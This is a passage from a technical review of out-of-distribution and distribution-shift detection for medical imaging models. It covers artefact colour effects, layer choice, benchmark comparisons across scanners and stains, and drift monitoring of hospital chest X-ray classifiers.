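The factory images add little evidence. The pill test has only 12 photographs with red ink and 6 with yellow, and the nut test has 8 with black and 8 with blue. KNN's AUROC on the nuts was 0.71 for one colour and 0.37 for the other, although both colours are about equally far from the colour of the metal. Anthony and colleagues also call blue the similar colour where they list the distances, but black where they give the results.

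### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Red and blue charts may differ in more than colour. For example, if one clinic used red charts and another used blue, a detector could be responding to differences between the clinics' cameras. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues outlined each chart and shifted its average colour while keeping its texture. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the average colour of a lesion.

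After the red, orange and yellow charts were turned black, they were no longer the easier ones to detect. For all 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors, the charts that now had the colour of a lesion were easier. This is the study's best evidence that colour itself affects detection, because if something else had made the first group easier, they should have stayed easier after the colour change.

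Recolouring also had effects that did not depend on the new colour. Residual's AUROC fell from about 0.93 to about 0.70 whichever way the colours changed, while that of DICE, a confidence-based detector, rose from below 0.60 to above 0.70 in both cases. Editing a chart may therefore make it easier or harder to detect, whatever the new colour. Comparing the two recoloured sets with each other, rather than with the originals, largely avoids this problem because both went through the same procedure.

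A second control changed the heart, the region the classifier relies on, and kept the artefact the same. The heart is bright in an ordinary X-ray, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. Its AUROC was on average 6.31% lower on the darkest squares (−3 on the brightness scale) than on the brightest (+3). Anthony and colleagues then reduced the heart's brightness to a third, trained new classifiers on these images, and pasted in squares as before. The order reversed, with AUROC 4.28% lower on the brightest squares than on the darkest.

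This comparison needs images of the same patients with bright hearts and with dark ones, which no hospital archive could provide. It shows that the training images determine which squares are easy to detect. It is weaker evidence that the important factor is what the classifier relies on, because darkening the hearts changed both the classifier's task and the general look of the training images. Training a classifier on the darkened images for a task unrelated to the heart could separate these two effects.

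### Why the direction of a change matters

To explain the drop for feature-based detectors, Anthony and colleagues look at how the training features vary. Let v₁, v₂, … be perpendicular directions along which the training features are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, and let dₖ be an image's displacement from the class mean along vₖ. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a simple sum:

M(x) = Σₖ dₖ²/λₖ

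Suppose an ink mark moves an image's features by 3 units. The move adds 9/25 = 0.36 to the squared distance if it is along a direction of variance 25, and 9 if it is along a direction of variance 1. The features would have to move 15 units along the first direction to add 9.

They hypothesise that colour changes lie mainly in high-variance directions. They measured how well each direction separates similar from dissimilar artefacts by AUROC, replacing any value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. In an early layer of a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between this measure and the direction's variance was 0.47, so directions with more variance tended to carry more of the colour difference.

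The correlation supports only part of the explanation, because it shows where the colours differ but not that dissimilar colours move images further along high-variance directions than red does. KNN is a partial exception, because it never divides by a variance and still had an ink gap of 16 points. A related reason might apply to KNN, since an image that moves 3 units along a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 5 still has training images close by.

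### Two remedies

The first remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images at random, known as colour jitter. The second was to find the directions most sensitive to colour and remove them before computing the score. Anthony and colleagues took the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar artefacts, made them the columns of a matrix U, and replaced each feature vector F with

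F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F

where I is the identity matrix. This deletes the part of F that lies along the five directions and leaves the rest unchanged. They found the directions using colour charts and then tested the method on ink. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance.

| | Red ink | Other ink | Gap | Change in ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.134 | – |
| Light jitter | 0.856 | 0.709 | 0.147 | −0.1 points |
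| Heavy jitter | 0.873 | 0.752 | 0.121 | −5.5 points |
| Five directions removed | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.017 | none |

Removing the directions nearly closed the gap between the two groups of colours. Jitter left the gap about as wide but improved detection of both groups. A hospital that expected mostly red ink would do better with light jitter. For the purple and black ink that dominates this archive, removing the directions works better and doesn't require retraining the classifier. Jitter was also less reliable with other detectors. With light jitter, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.698 to 0.635 on red ink and rose from 0.687 to 0.718 on the other colours, so red ink became the harder group to detect.

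Removing directions can make detection worse. The AUROC on the other inks was 0.670 with two directions removed and 0.758 with five, but it fell to 0.594 with ten and to 0.470, which is below chance, with twenty. A developer would need OOD images to find the best number to remove. The method also made one feature-based detector, XOOD-M, worse on every colour of ink and chart. Because it needs examples of artefacts sorted by colour, the method can correct only for kinds of variation that the developer already knows about.

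### The best layer depends on the artefact

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) had already studied the choice of layer in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They computed the distance after every operation in a ResNet-18 trained on chest X-rays. They first pasted in grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and the early layers detected squares best. The last hidden layer, where researchers commonly apply the Mahalanobis distance, did poorly.

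When a white ring replaced the squares, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. Combining layers did not remove the problem, because the weights that worked best for one artefact worsened detection of the other.

To test whether the same pattern holds for real differences, Anthony and Kamnitsas hand-labelled half of the frontal scans in a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs, using scans without medical devices, and used scans with pacemakers as OOD data. For a second test, they constructed a split with men's scans as training data and women's as OOD data. The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18.

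| | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

Pacemakers were easiest to detect after the 51st operation and women's scans after the 44th. The synthetic test correctly indicated that the last hidden layer is a poor choice and that no single layer suits every kind of shift. But it would have been a bad way to choose the layer, because squares were easiest to detect early in the network and pacemakers in the deepest of its four sections. Finding the best layer also requires OOD images, so the best-layer figures are upper limits on what one layer could achieve in practice.

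Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running a separate detector on each of the four sections and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. With thresholds tuned on the two real tasks, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of OOD scans flagged and the share of ID scans accepted) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination. Because of the tuning, 71.4% is again an upper limit. Using several detectors also produces more false alarms than using one. If each flagged 5% of ID scans and their false alarms were independent, the four together would flag about 19%.

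### Confident predictions caused by real artefacts

Confidence-based detectors don't require choosing a layer, but they depend on artefacts making the classifier less confident. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested that assumption on 250 skin photographs containing a ruler and 228 breast ultrasound images with written annotations, using classifiers trained on images without these artefacts. They made a second version of each of the 478 images by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. They preferred this to using an image generator, which might have introduced a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis.

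Comparing the two versions showed that an artefact can lead a network to predict as confidently as it does on ID images. Anthony and Kamnitsas offer two reasons. The artefact may resemble a brightness pattern that went with one diagnosis in the training data. Theoretical work has also shown that networks of this common type can give high confidence to images far from their training data.

The table gives AUROCs on a ResNet-18 for detecting the artefact and for detecting wrong diagnoses.

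| | Ruler | Errors, skin | Annotation | Errors, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

MSP did not separate photographs with rulers from those without, so the rulers did not lower confidence overall. In the later study by Anthony and colleagues, MSP's AUROC for colour charts on a VGG16 was about 0.45, meaning photographs with a chart tended to get slightly higher confidence than clean ones.

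MSP was better at detecting errors, as in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, but the edited images show a problem with that comparison. Some diagnoses were correct with the artefact and wrong without it. Such diagnoses made up a larger share of the predictions on OOD images after Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded those with low MSP. They count as successes in a measure of error detection, although they would become errors if the next clinic used rulers on a different mix of patients.

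It is less clear how many of these diagnoses depended on the artefact, because covering any part of an image can change the prediction. Covering a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how often that happens.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of detector, first discarding images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with a low MSP. The remaining predictions were more accurate than those on the original test sets, and fewer of them came from images with artefacts. However, the two filters together discarded more images than either one alone.

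### Choosing artefacts for a test

Whether MSP or the Mahalanobis distance works better for the skin classifier depends on the ink used in the test. The Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC on red ink (0.770 against 0.698), but MSP has the higher AUROC on the other inks (0.687 against 0.636). On charts of any colour, the Mahalanobis distance is higher by about 0.4. All of these are real artefacts from one archive, so a test is not necessarily representative just because it uses real images.

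It is better to report AUROC separately for each ink colour, with the number of images, than to pool the colours. Because red ink is so rare in the archive, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on all the ink photographs together would be about 0.64, and a detector that missed every red mark would score almost the same as one that caught them all.

Synthetic artefacts are useful when natural ones are scarce. With only 22 red marks available, a developer could recolour several hundred purple ones, or paste in marks of the same shape in a range of colours and sizes, some close to the colour of a lesion and some far from it. Recolouring some purple marks a slightly different shade of purple would show how much of any difference comes from the editing. The developer should also choose the layer and the threshold before looking at the results, since a deployed detector cannot switch to the best layer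 for each artefact.

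## Scanners, stains and hospitals as sources of shift

An ink mark or colour chart changes part of an image, but a new scanner, a different stain or another hospital's procedures can change all of it. The retinal classifier at Moorfields failed after such a change. Researchers have tested detectors on many of these changes, and some have also tested the same detectors on synthetic corruptions.

### How OpenMIBOOD groups its data

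*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design of OpenOOD to medical images. Its three benchmarks are built from 14 datasets, and each has its own classifier and three groups of test data.

| | Tissue under the microscope | Endoscopy | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Dividing cells, lookalikes, or neither | Surgical instruments, or none | Normal or Alzheimer's disease |
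| Covariate-shifted | Other imaging devices | Frames with smoke | Another scanner, or another type of MRI image |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, some from dogs, mostly with other equipment or staining | Other instruments and operations, including robotic surgery on pigs | Strokes, brain tumours, and CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with different stains | Bowel polyps and eye surgery | Hearts and abdomens |

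Gutbrod and colleagues constructed some of the groups by splitting datasets, and they did not alter any images to create a shift. For example, they sorted frames from the same gallbladder operations by the amount of smoke and held back every brain scan from one model of Siemens scanner.

The distinction between covariate-shifted and near-OOD data partly depends on judgement. The CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, and the labels "normal" and "Alzheimer's" still apply, so the usual definition would count them as covariate-shifted. Gutbrod and colleagues called them near-OOD because nobody could reasonably expect a classifier trained on MRI scans to classify them correctly.

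Zhang and colleagues put covariate-shifted images in the ID pool. Gutbrod and colleagues instead measure how well detectors separate such images from ID images. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce to make a model robust to these shifts, and that detecting the shifts may then help more.

They tested 24 post-hoc detectors, which work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The table gives AUROCs for six of them, including two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. One uses the second-to-last layer, and the other combines distances from all the intermediate layers.

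| | Tissue, covariate | Tissue, near | Endoscopy, covariate | Endoscopy, near | MRI, covariate | MRI, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| KNN | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MSP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
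| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

MSP and the energy score, which use only the classifier's output, did worse than chance on smoke and on the covariate-shifted brain scans. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 92% of near-OOD images on average, and ViM accepted 49%.

The endoscopy classifier was sometimes more confident about OOD instruments than ID ones. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for ID instruments and 94% for instruments from the robotic operations on pigs. It seems to have used "grasper" for instruments that fitted no other class.

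Smoke was hard to detect for a different reason. The classifier had learned to rely on image regions containing instruments, and smoke often filled other parts of the frame, so the classifier's features probably captured little of it. A classifier trained to recognize organs might have been more sensitive to smoke.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the all-layers Mahalanobis distance's results, which look almost good enough for practical use, may be misleading. The method almost perfectly separated one group of tissue images that differed from the training data in animal species, scanner and institution as well as cancer type. It did much worse on another human cancer from the same scanner and institution as the training data. Much of its success therefore comes from recognising different equipment, so a hospital that relied on it to find unfamiliar diseases could be disappointed.

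The score also benefited from layer weights derived from a validation set containing both ID and OOD examples, with the OOD examples drawn from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. A hospital might not have comparable examples, because it rarely has images from a scanner it has not yet bought.

### Why rankings from photographs did not carry over

ASH detected near-OOD images better than KNN on ImageNet but worse on the medical data, where its average near-OOD AUROC was 0.58 and KNN's was 0.72. More generally, scores based on logits or probabilities did better on photographs, while those based on features did better on medical images. ViM, which uses both logits and features, came closest to doing well on both kinds of image, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.81 on the medical data and 0.72 on ImageNet.

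Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than ImageNet images. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in their tissue and endoscopy data, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. Medical classifiers also have few classes. Both facts could make in-distribution features cluster tightly, which would make an unusual distance from those clusters more informative.

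Another possible explanation is the type of shift. Most of the medical near-OOD sets combine new content with new equipment, while the ImageNet near-OOD sets differ mainly in content. If features are especially good at showing which equipment produced an image, feature-based scores would have an advantage on the medical sets for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava held out classes from a breast cancer archive and a colon tissue archive and used them as OOD data. ViM was usually the best single-model detector, followed by KNN and the Mahalanobis distance. New equipment cannot fully explain this ranking, because the known and held-out classes came from the same archives.

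### Finding errors in corrupted tissue images

Oh and colleagues also corrupted their ID test images by computer to imitate digitisation faults, blur, colour changes and artefacts. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well a score separated the corrupted images that the classifier got wrong from those it got right, so a detector did not have to flag every corrupted image. A PRR of 100% means that the score ranks every error as more doubtful than any correct prediction, and 0% means that it does no better than random rejection.

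The table gives results for a vision transformer pretrained on tissue from many cancers. The corruptions lowered its accuracy from 97% to 84% on colon tissue and from 96% to 67% on breast tissue.

| | New colon classes, AUROC | Colon errors, PRR | New breast classes, AUROC | Breast errors, PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.856 | 61% | 0.772 | 46% |
| KNN | 0.908 | 44% | 0.727 | 19% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.921 | 23% | 0.805 | 10% |
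| ViM | 0.927 | 31% | 0.821 | 17% |

ViM was the best of the four at finding new classes, but MSP was far better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues also found MSP better than the Mahalanobis distance at catching errors at a new hospital. In this case, the same detector, MSP, did better on both computed corruptions and a real change of site.

However, the agreement depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled tissue images, the Mahalanobis distance found errors on the corrupted breast images better than MSP (33% against 21%). Oh and colleagues conclude that no detector is best for every dataset, network and purpose. They suggest pairing ViM with MSP. The pair needs only one network and did about as well as an ensemble of four, or better.

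### Real and computed changes in 3D scans

*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) includes both synthetic and natural shift in one benchmark. It used two segmentation models, which mark the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that belong to a structure. One model outlined nodules in chest CT scans, and the other a benign tumour in brain MRI scans. Seven tests used real scans from other scanners, patient groups or parts of the body, and six used scans altered by computer.

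They compared existing detectors with a simple one of their own that needs no neural network:

1. Resample each scan to the same voxel size and scale its brightness to run from 0 to 1.
2. Count how many voxels fall into each of many narrow brightness ranges, which gives a histogram.
3. Compress the histogram, keeping 99.99% of the variation among training scans.
4. Measure its distance from the nearest training scan.

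Another detector, SVD, summarises the segmentation network's features and also measures the distance to the nearest training scan. G-ODIN changes the network's output layer, and the entropy score measures how uncertain the network's predictions are for the voxels it marks.

The remaining detector in the table comes from the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD). According to Gutbrod and colleagues, the challenge used brain MRI and abdominal CT scans as ID data, and its test set mixed artificially damaged or altered scans with scans showing unfamiliar medical conditions. Results varied widely by type of anomaly, and no entry was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

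The winning approach in 2021 pasted artificial anomalies into training scans and taught a network to outline them. Vasiliuk and colleagues implemented it with improvements from the best 2022 entry. The table gives the percentage of shifted scans that each detector wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution scans, so lower is better.

| | Histogram | SVD | MOOD winner | G-ODIN | Entropy |
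|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other scanners, CT | 88 | 89 | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| Other scanners, MRI | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 89 |
| COVID-19 patients, CT | 54 | 75 | 51 | 54 | 87 |
| Computed local damage, CT | 49 | 37 | 11 | 89 | 81 |
| Computed local damage, MRI | 47 | 33 | 30 | 56 | 75 |
| Computed patient movement, MRI | 0 | 58 | 73 | 93 | 91 |

When the scanner changed, the histogram, SVD and G-ODIN detectors caught every MRI scan from the other dataset but missed about nine in ten CT scans. This is probably because CT scanners record brightness on a common physical scale, whereas MRI brightness has no such scale and depends more on the machine and its settings. A developer who tested a detector on a new MRI scanner would therefore learn little about how it handles a new CT scanner.

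The local damage consisted of blur, noise or altered contrast in a random part of the scan. The MOOD winner detected it best, probably because it had trained on similar anomalies, but it missed most scans with simulated movement. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that no medical imaging process produces this local damage, so they see no clinical value in detecting it. The MOOD winner also did best on a real shift, CT scans from other scanners, but it still accepted 73% of them, which is far too many.

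A developer who tested G-ODIN only on synthetic changes would have rejected it. The detector accepted between 56% and 93% of the altered scans as in-distribution, but it flagged every scan from the other MRI scanners.

On average, the real shifts were easier to detect than the computed ones. Over all the tests, SVD accepted 25% of scans with real shifts and 37% of those with computed shifts, the MOOD winner accepted 33% and 46%, and G-ODIN accepted 40% and 79%. These averages depend heavily on which shifts the researchers included. For example, head scans are easy to tell from chest scans, and all three distance-based methods in the study did so perfectly.

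Vasiliuk and colleagues also tested the synthetic changes at five levels of strength. Most detectors improved as the change grew stronger, and the histogram method detected some changes even at the weakest level. The MOOD winner's performance depended more on the kind of change than on its strength. It caught nearly all local damage and elastic distortion at every level, but failed on movement and on MRI spike noise.

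In one real shift, from MRI scans of brains with tumours to scans of healthy brains, the histogram, SVD and G-ODIN detectors flagged every healthy scan. The segmentation model often correctly marks nothing in a healthy brain, so many of these flags would reject correct results. The healthy scans also came from other manufacturers and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans, so it is unclear whether the detectors responded to the missing tumours or to these other differences.

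### Corruptions compared with a new camera or stain

The comparison of scanners covered only two classifiers' worth of real equipment changes. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, ran a similar comparison on two-dimensional images. Their ID data were skin images taken through a dermatoscope, colon tissue with a standard stain, and ordinary photographs of the retina. For each they had computed corruptions and a real change:

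- skin lesions photographed with smartphones
- lung tissue with a different stain
- ultra-wide-field images of the retina

All six methods in the comparison train with extra OOD images. MARVEL, the paper's own method, combines several classifiers suited to common or rare classes with a simple extra layer that learns to recognise outliers. The classifiers and this layer all use the same features. The table gives AUROCs.

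| | Skin, smartphone | Skin, corrupted | Tissue, new stain | Tissue, corrupted | Retina, wide-field | Retina, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| PASCL | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| EAT | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| PATT | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| COCL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
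| MARVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MARVEL did best in all six columns. Among the five older methods, the rank correlation between results on corrupted images and results under the real change was 0.4 for skin, 0.5 for tissue and 0.7 for the retina. Corrupted images therefore gave some guidance about how the methods would rank under the real change, though five methods are too few for these correlations to be precise. PASCL was the best of the five on smartphone photographs but ranked fourth on corrupted skin images.

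Every method detected the new stain more easily than the corruptions. In the BROAD benchmark, by contrast, detectors caught strong corruptions far better than ordinary photographs from another collection. The result in MARVEL arose because the real changes were large, not because its corruptions were mild. Some corruptions deleted half the pixels or shrank the image to between 2% and 10% of its resolution. The tissue with the new stain also came from a different organ, so the AUROC does not measure the effect of staining alone.

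Some of the corruptions, such as simulated sun flare, have little to do with medicine. Anudeep and Sundaresan report one average for all the corruptions, so readers cannot tell whether the plausible ones, such as compression and motion blur, predict the real changes better.

A detector's success with new cameras or stains is also a poor guide to its success with new diseases. When the researchers held out classes from the original datasets, AUROC was 0.50 to 0.60 for the retina, 0.52 to 0.69 for tissue, and 0.45 to 0.54 for skin. The skin figures need some caution because the published class list includes melanoma in both the known and the held-out classes. That may be a misprint, but a real overlap would make the two groups harder to separate.

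### Photographs of everyday objects

Photographs of everyday objects, which many medical benchmarks include as an easy case, can be hard to detect even for methods that train on outliers. In Anudeep and Sundaresan's tests, COCL separated such photographs from skin images perfectly, but OE had an AUROC of only 0.55. With colon tissue as ID data, EAT reached an AUROC of 0.90, but the threshold that accepted 95% of tissue images also accepted 97% of the photographs.

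In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues found similar problems in models that match medical images to written descriptions. The table gives AUROCs for MCM, a score that measures how far the best-matching description stands out from the rest. The middle column uses wide-field images for the retina model, CT scans for the chest X-ray model, and colon tissue for the lung tissue model.

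| | New diseases | Other device or organ | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (retina) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| UniMed-CLIP (chest X-ray) | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| QuiltNet (lung tissue) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The chest X-ray model separated CT scans from X-rays better than it did everyday photographs from X-rays. With a different set of descriptions, the gap widened, with scores of 0.80 for CT scans and 0.13 for photographs. Ju and colleagues explain that some medical models assign nearly all everyday photographs to one medical class with high confidence.

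The general-purpose CLIP model, in contrast, detected the everyday photographs with an AUROC above 0.99 but failed to classify the medical images. A hospital may still want to reject a photograph that someone uploads by accident, but a model's ability to detect such photographs does not show that it can detect images from a new scanner or classify medical images correctly.

More detailed descriptions, which included the imaging method and visible signs of disease, raised FLAIR's AUROC on wide-field images from 0.42 to 0.88. The same approach lowered UniMed-CLIP's AUROC on everyday photographs from 0.63 to 0.35, so a change that helps detect one shift can make another harder to detect.

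### Scanner settings as a constructed split

Scans from one machine can also differ because operators chose different settings. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017. They divided the scans by exposure time, tube current (which controls the strength of the X-ray beam), slice thickness and pixel spacing. For exposure time, scans of 1,000 milliseconds served as ID and scans of 1,831 to 2,289 milliseconds as OOD. For tube current, the ID value was 300 and the OOD values ranged from 305 to 490.

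The scans and settings are real, but the researchers constructed the split by deciding which settings the model would train on. They used the larger group as in-distribution (ID) data and tested on 100 scans from each group. Settings on either side of the split can be very close, since a tube current of 305 differs from 300 by less than 2%. If settings changed over the years, the groups may also differ in scanners, patients and treatment.

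The models predicted how long patients would survive or stay free of recurrence. The concordance index measures how well such a model orders patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table gives results for overall survival.

| | Exposure time | Tube current | Slice thickness | Pixel spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance, ID | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.716 |
| Concordance, OOD | 0.686 | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
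| MSP, AUROC | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.547 |
| Energy, AUROC | 0.381 | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.394 |
| HazardDev, AUROC | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.542 | 0.604 |

MSP was close to chance on average, and the energy score tended to rank ID scans as more unusual than OOD ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the survival model's outputs. Its logits describe risk over a series of time intervals, so a large logit need not mean confidence, whereas in an ordinary classifier it usually means strong evidence for a class.

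HazardDev, their alternative, uses the hazard h(t), which is the probability that the event happens in interval t if it has not happened earlier. It compares a patient's predicted hazard with the average in the training data, h̄(t):

HazardDev(x) = Σₜ [hₓ(t) − h̄(t)]

Despite its name, the score flags high predicted risk rather than any deviation from the average, because the differences keep their signs. A patient whose predicted hazard is below average in every interval gets a negative score and looks safe, however unusual the scan. The OOD scans had higher predicted hazards on average, which could be due to the scanner settings or to sicker patients in the OOD group.

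HazardDev's average AUROC for overall survival was only 0.59. With 100 scans in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, which makes many differences between individual results small compared with the noise.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the shifts that reduced concordance most were the easiest to detect. Over 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the rank correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the loss of concordance was only 0.05. The losses are uncertain, however, which weakens this evidence. The largest, from 0.891 to 0.593, was in predicting the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body under a change of exposure time. Only about 12% of all patients had that event, or roughly 12 in a typical test group of 100.

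### The task the base classifier learned

Survival prediction weakened detectors that rely on class confidence. A study of fetal ultrasound tested the effect of the task more directly by changing the classifier under the same detectors. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained networks on one collection of images to predict one of four things:

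- the part of the fetus in view (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest)
- the model of ultrasound scanner
- the type of image file, such as a colour Doppler image
- the mother's body mass index group

The hospital needs only the first of these predictions. The labels for the others are already in the training images' file headers, so they require no extra labelling. Training networks for each task with eight methods of estimating uncertainty, five times per method, gave 160 networks.

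The tests covered two natural shifts. One dataset came from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and the other came from African clinics with simpler scanners and poorer images. The African images were significantly easier to detect as out-of-distribution, and the body-part classifiers lost the most accuracy on them. The more harmful shift was therefore easier to detect, unlike in CURE-OOD. Accuracy also fell on the dataset from the similarly equipped site, where the shift was harder to detect.

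For both datasets and almost every uncertainty method, networks trained to recognise scanners were the best detectors. This makes sense because telling scanners apart requires information about noise and texture, which a network doesn't need for classifying body parts.

The result changed when the shift was anatomical. Networks trained to recognise body parts were clearly best on images of other fetal views from the original collection, but the scanner networks were slightly ahead on other views from the second site, perhaps because some of those images came from different ultrasound probes. The same uncertainty method could therefore perform well or poorly depending on the base classifier and the shift.

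Wong and colleagues also used the scores to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. They progressively removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Networks trained on body parts generally gave better results than the scanner networks, even though they were worse at detecting the new datasets. An unfamiliar scanner does not make every image hard to classify, and a scanner network is not trained to detect when a chest looks like an abdomen.

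A hospital could use a network trained to recognise scanners to warn staff when the incoming images have changed, and use the body-part classifier's uncertainty to choose which individual images a person should check.

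## Monitoring hospital models as their data change

A hospital can find out whether incoming images have changed by comparing a batch of recent images with a batch from before the model went into use. This test can detect differences that are far too small to see in a single image, but it doesn't show which patients' images need a check.

### A two-sample test

The standard method is a two-sample test, which has four steps:

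1. Take a reference batch of ID inputs.
2. Take a new batch from the current inputs.
3. Compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two batches are.
4. Work out how large the statistic gets by chance when nothing has changed, and raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of those chance values.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, carry out the last step by shuffling. They compare 200 reference chest X-rays with 200 new ones, then pool all 400 and recompute the statistic for 999 random splits into two groups of 200. If 24 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 24)/(1 + 999) = 0.025, which is below 0.05, so the test raises an alarm.

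Their statistic is an approximation to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a common choice for images. A function φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the statistic is the squared distance between the two batch averages:

MMD² ≈ ‖mean φ(x) − mean φ(y)‖²

Because φ is nonlinear, the averages can differ even when two batches have the same mean but a different spread.

A simpler statistic shows how batch size matters. Suppose the average brightness of a hospital's X-rays varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 20 units, and a software update makes new images 4 units brighter. For a single image this is almost undetectable, with an AUROC of 0.56. Now compare the mean brightness of two batches of n images each. The difference between the means has a standard error of 20·√(2/n), so a test for brighter images that allows 5% false alarms has its threshold at 1.645 times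 that. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the probability of an alarm, known as the test's power, is

power = Φ(δ·√(n/2) − 1.645)

The 4-unit change gives δ = 0.2. The table also includes a 1-unit change (δ = 0.05), which we can assume has no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

| Images per batch | Difference that triggers an alarm | Power, 4-unit change | Power, 1-unit change |
|---|---|---|---|
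| 50 | 6.6 units | 26% | 8% |
| 200 | 3.3 units | 64% | 13% |
| 500 | 2.1 units | 94% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 0.7 units | over 99% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 units | over 99% | over 99% |

With 20,000 images per batch, the test nearly always flags the harmless change. The alarm is correct, because the images are brighter, but the hospital has no reason to stop using the model because of it. A smaller p-value does not indicate a more harmful shift, since it also depends on the number of images. The hospital could ignore differences below 3 units, but choosing such a threshold is much harder when the statistic combines hundreds of features and nobody knows what size of difference matters.

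Large batches also take time to collect. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day needs 5 days to fill a batch of 500 and 40 days to fill one of 4,000. Testing more often produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate produces two or three a year even if nothing changes.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. The classifier they monitored predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to image features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images), to the classifier's 14 outputs, and to both together. Testing only the outputs is called black box shift detection (BBSD).

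For the natural shift, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from a later window, leaving 30 days between the two, and moved both windows forward through time. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The researchers do not state how long the delay was, but their design made some delay likely. A new window contains few COVID-19 images at first, and when patient numbers fell early in the pandemic, they had to lengthen the windows to find 500 images.

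The classifier's average AUROC across the 14 findings stayed about the same throughout, even when the alarm sounded. This is limited reassurance, because COVID-19 was not one of the findings, so the AUROC could not reflect the classifier's inability to name it. Software also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can make such automatic labels less reliable.

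Because both windows move, the test detects recent change rather than distance from the training data. Slow drift could therefore take the images far from that data without ever producing a large difference between two neighbouring windows. A fixed reference batch from before deployment would avoid this, though seasonal changes might then set off repeated alarms.

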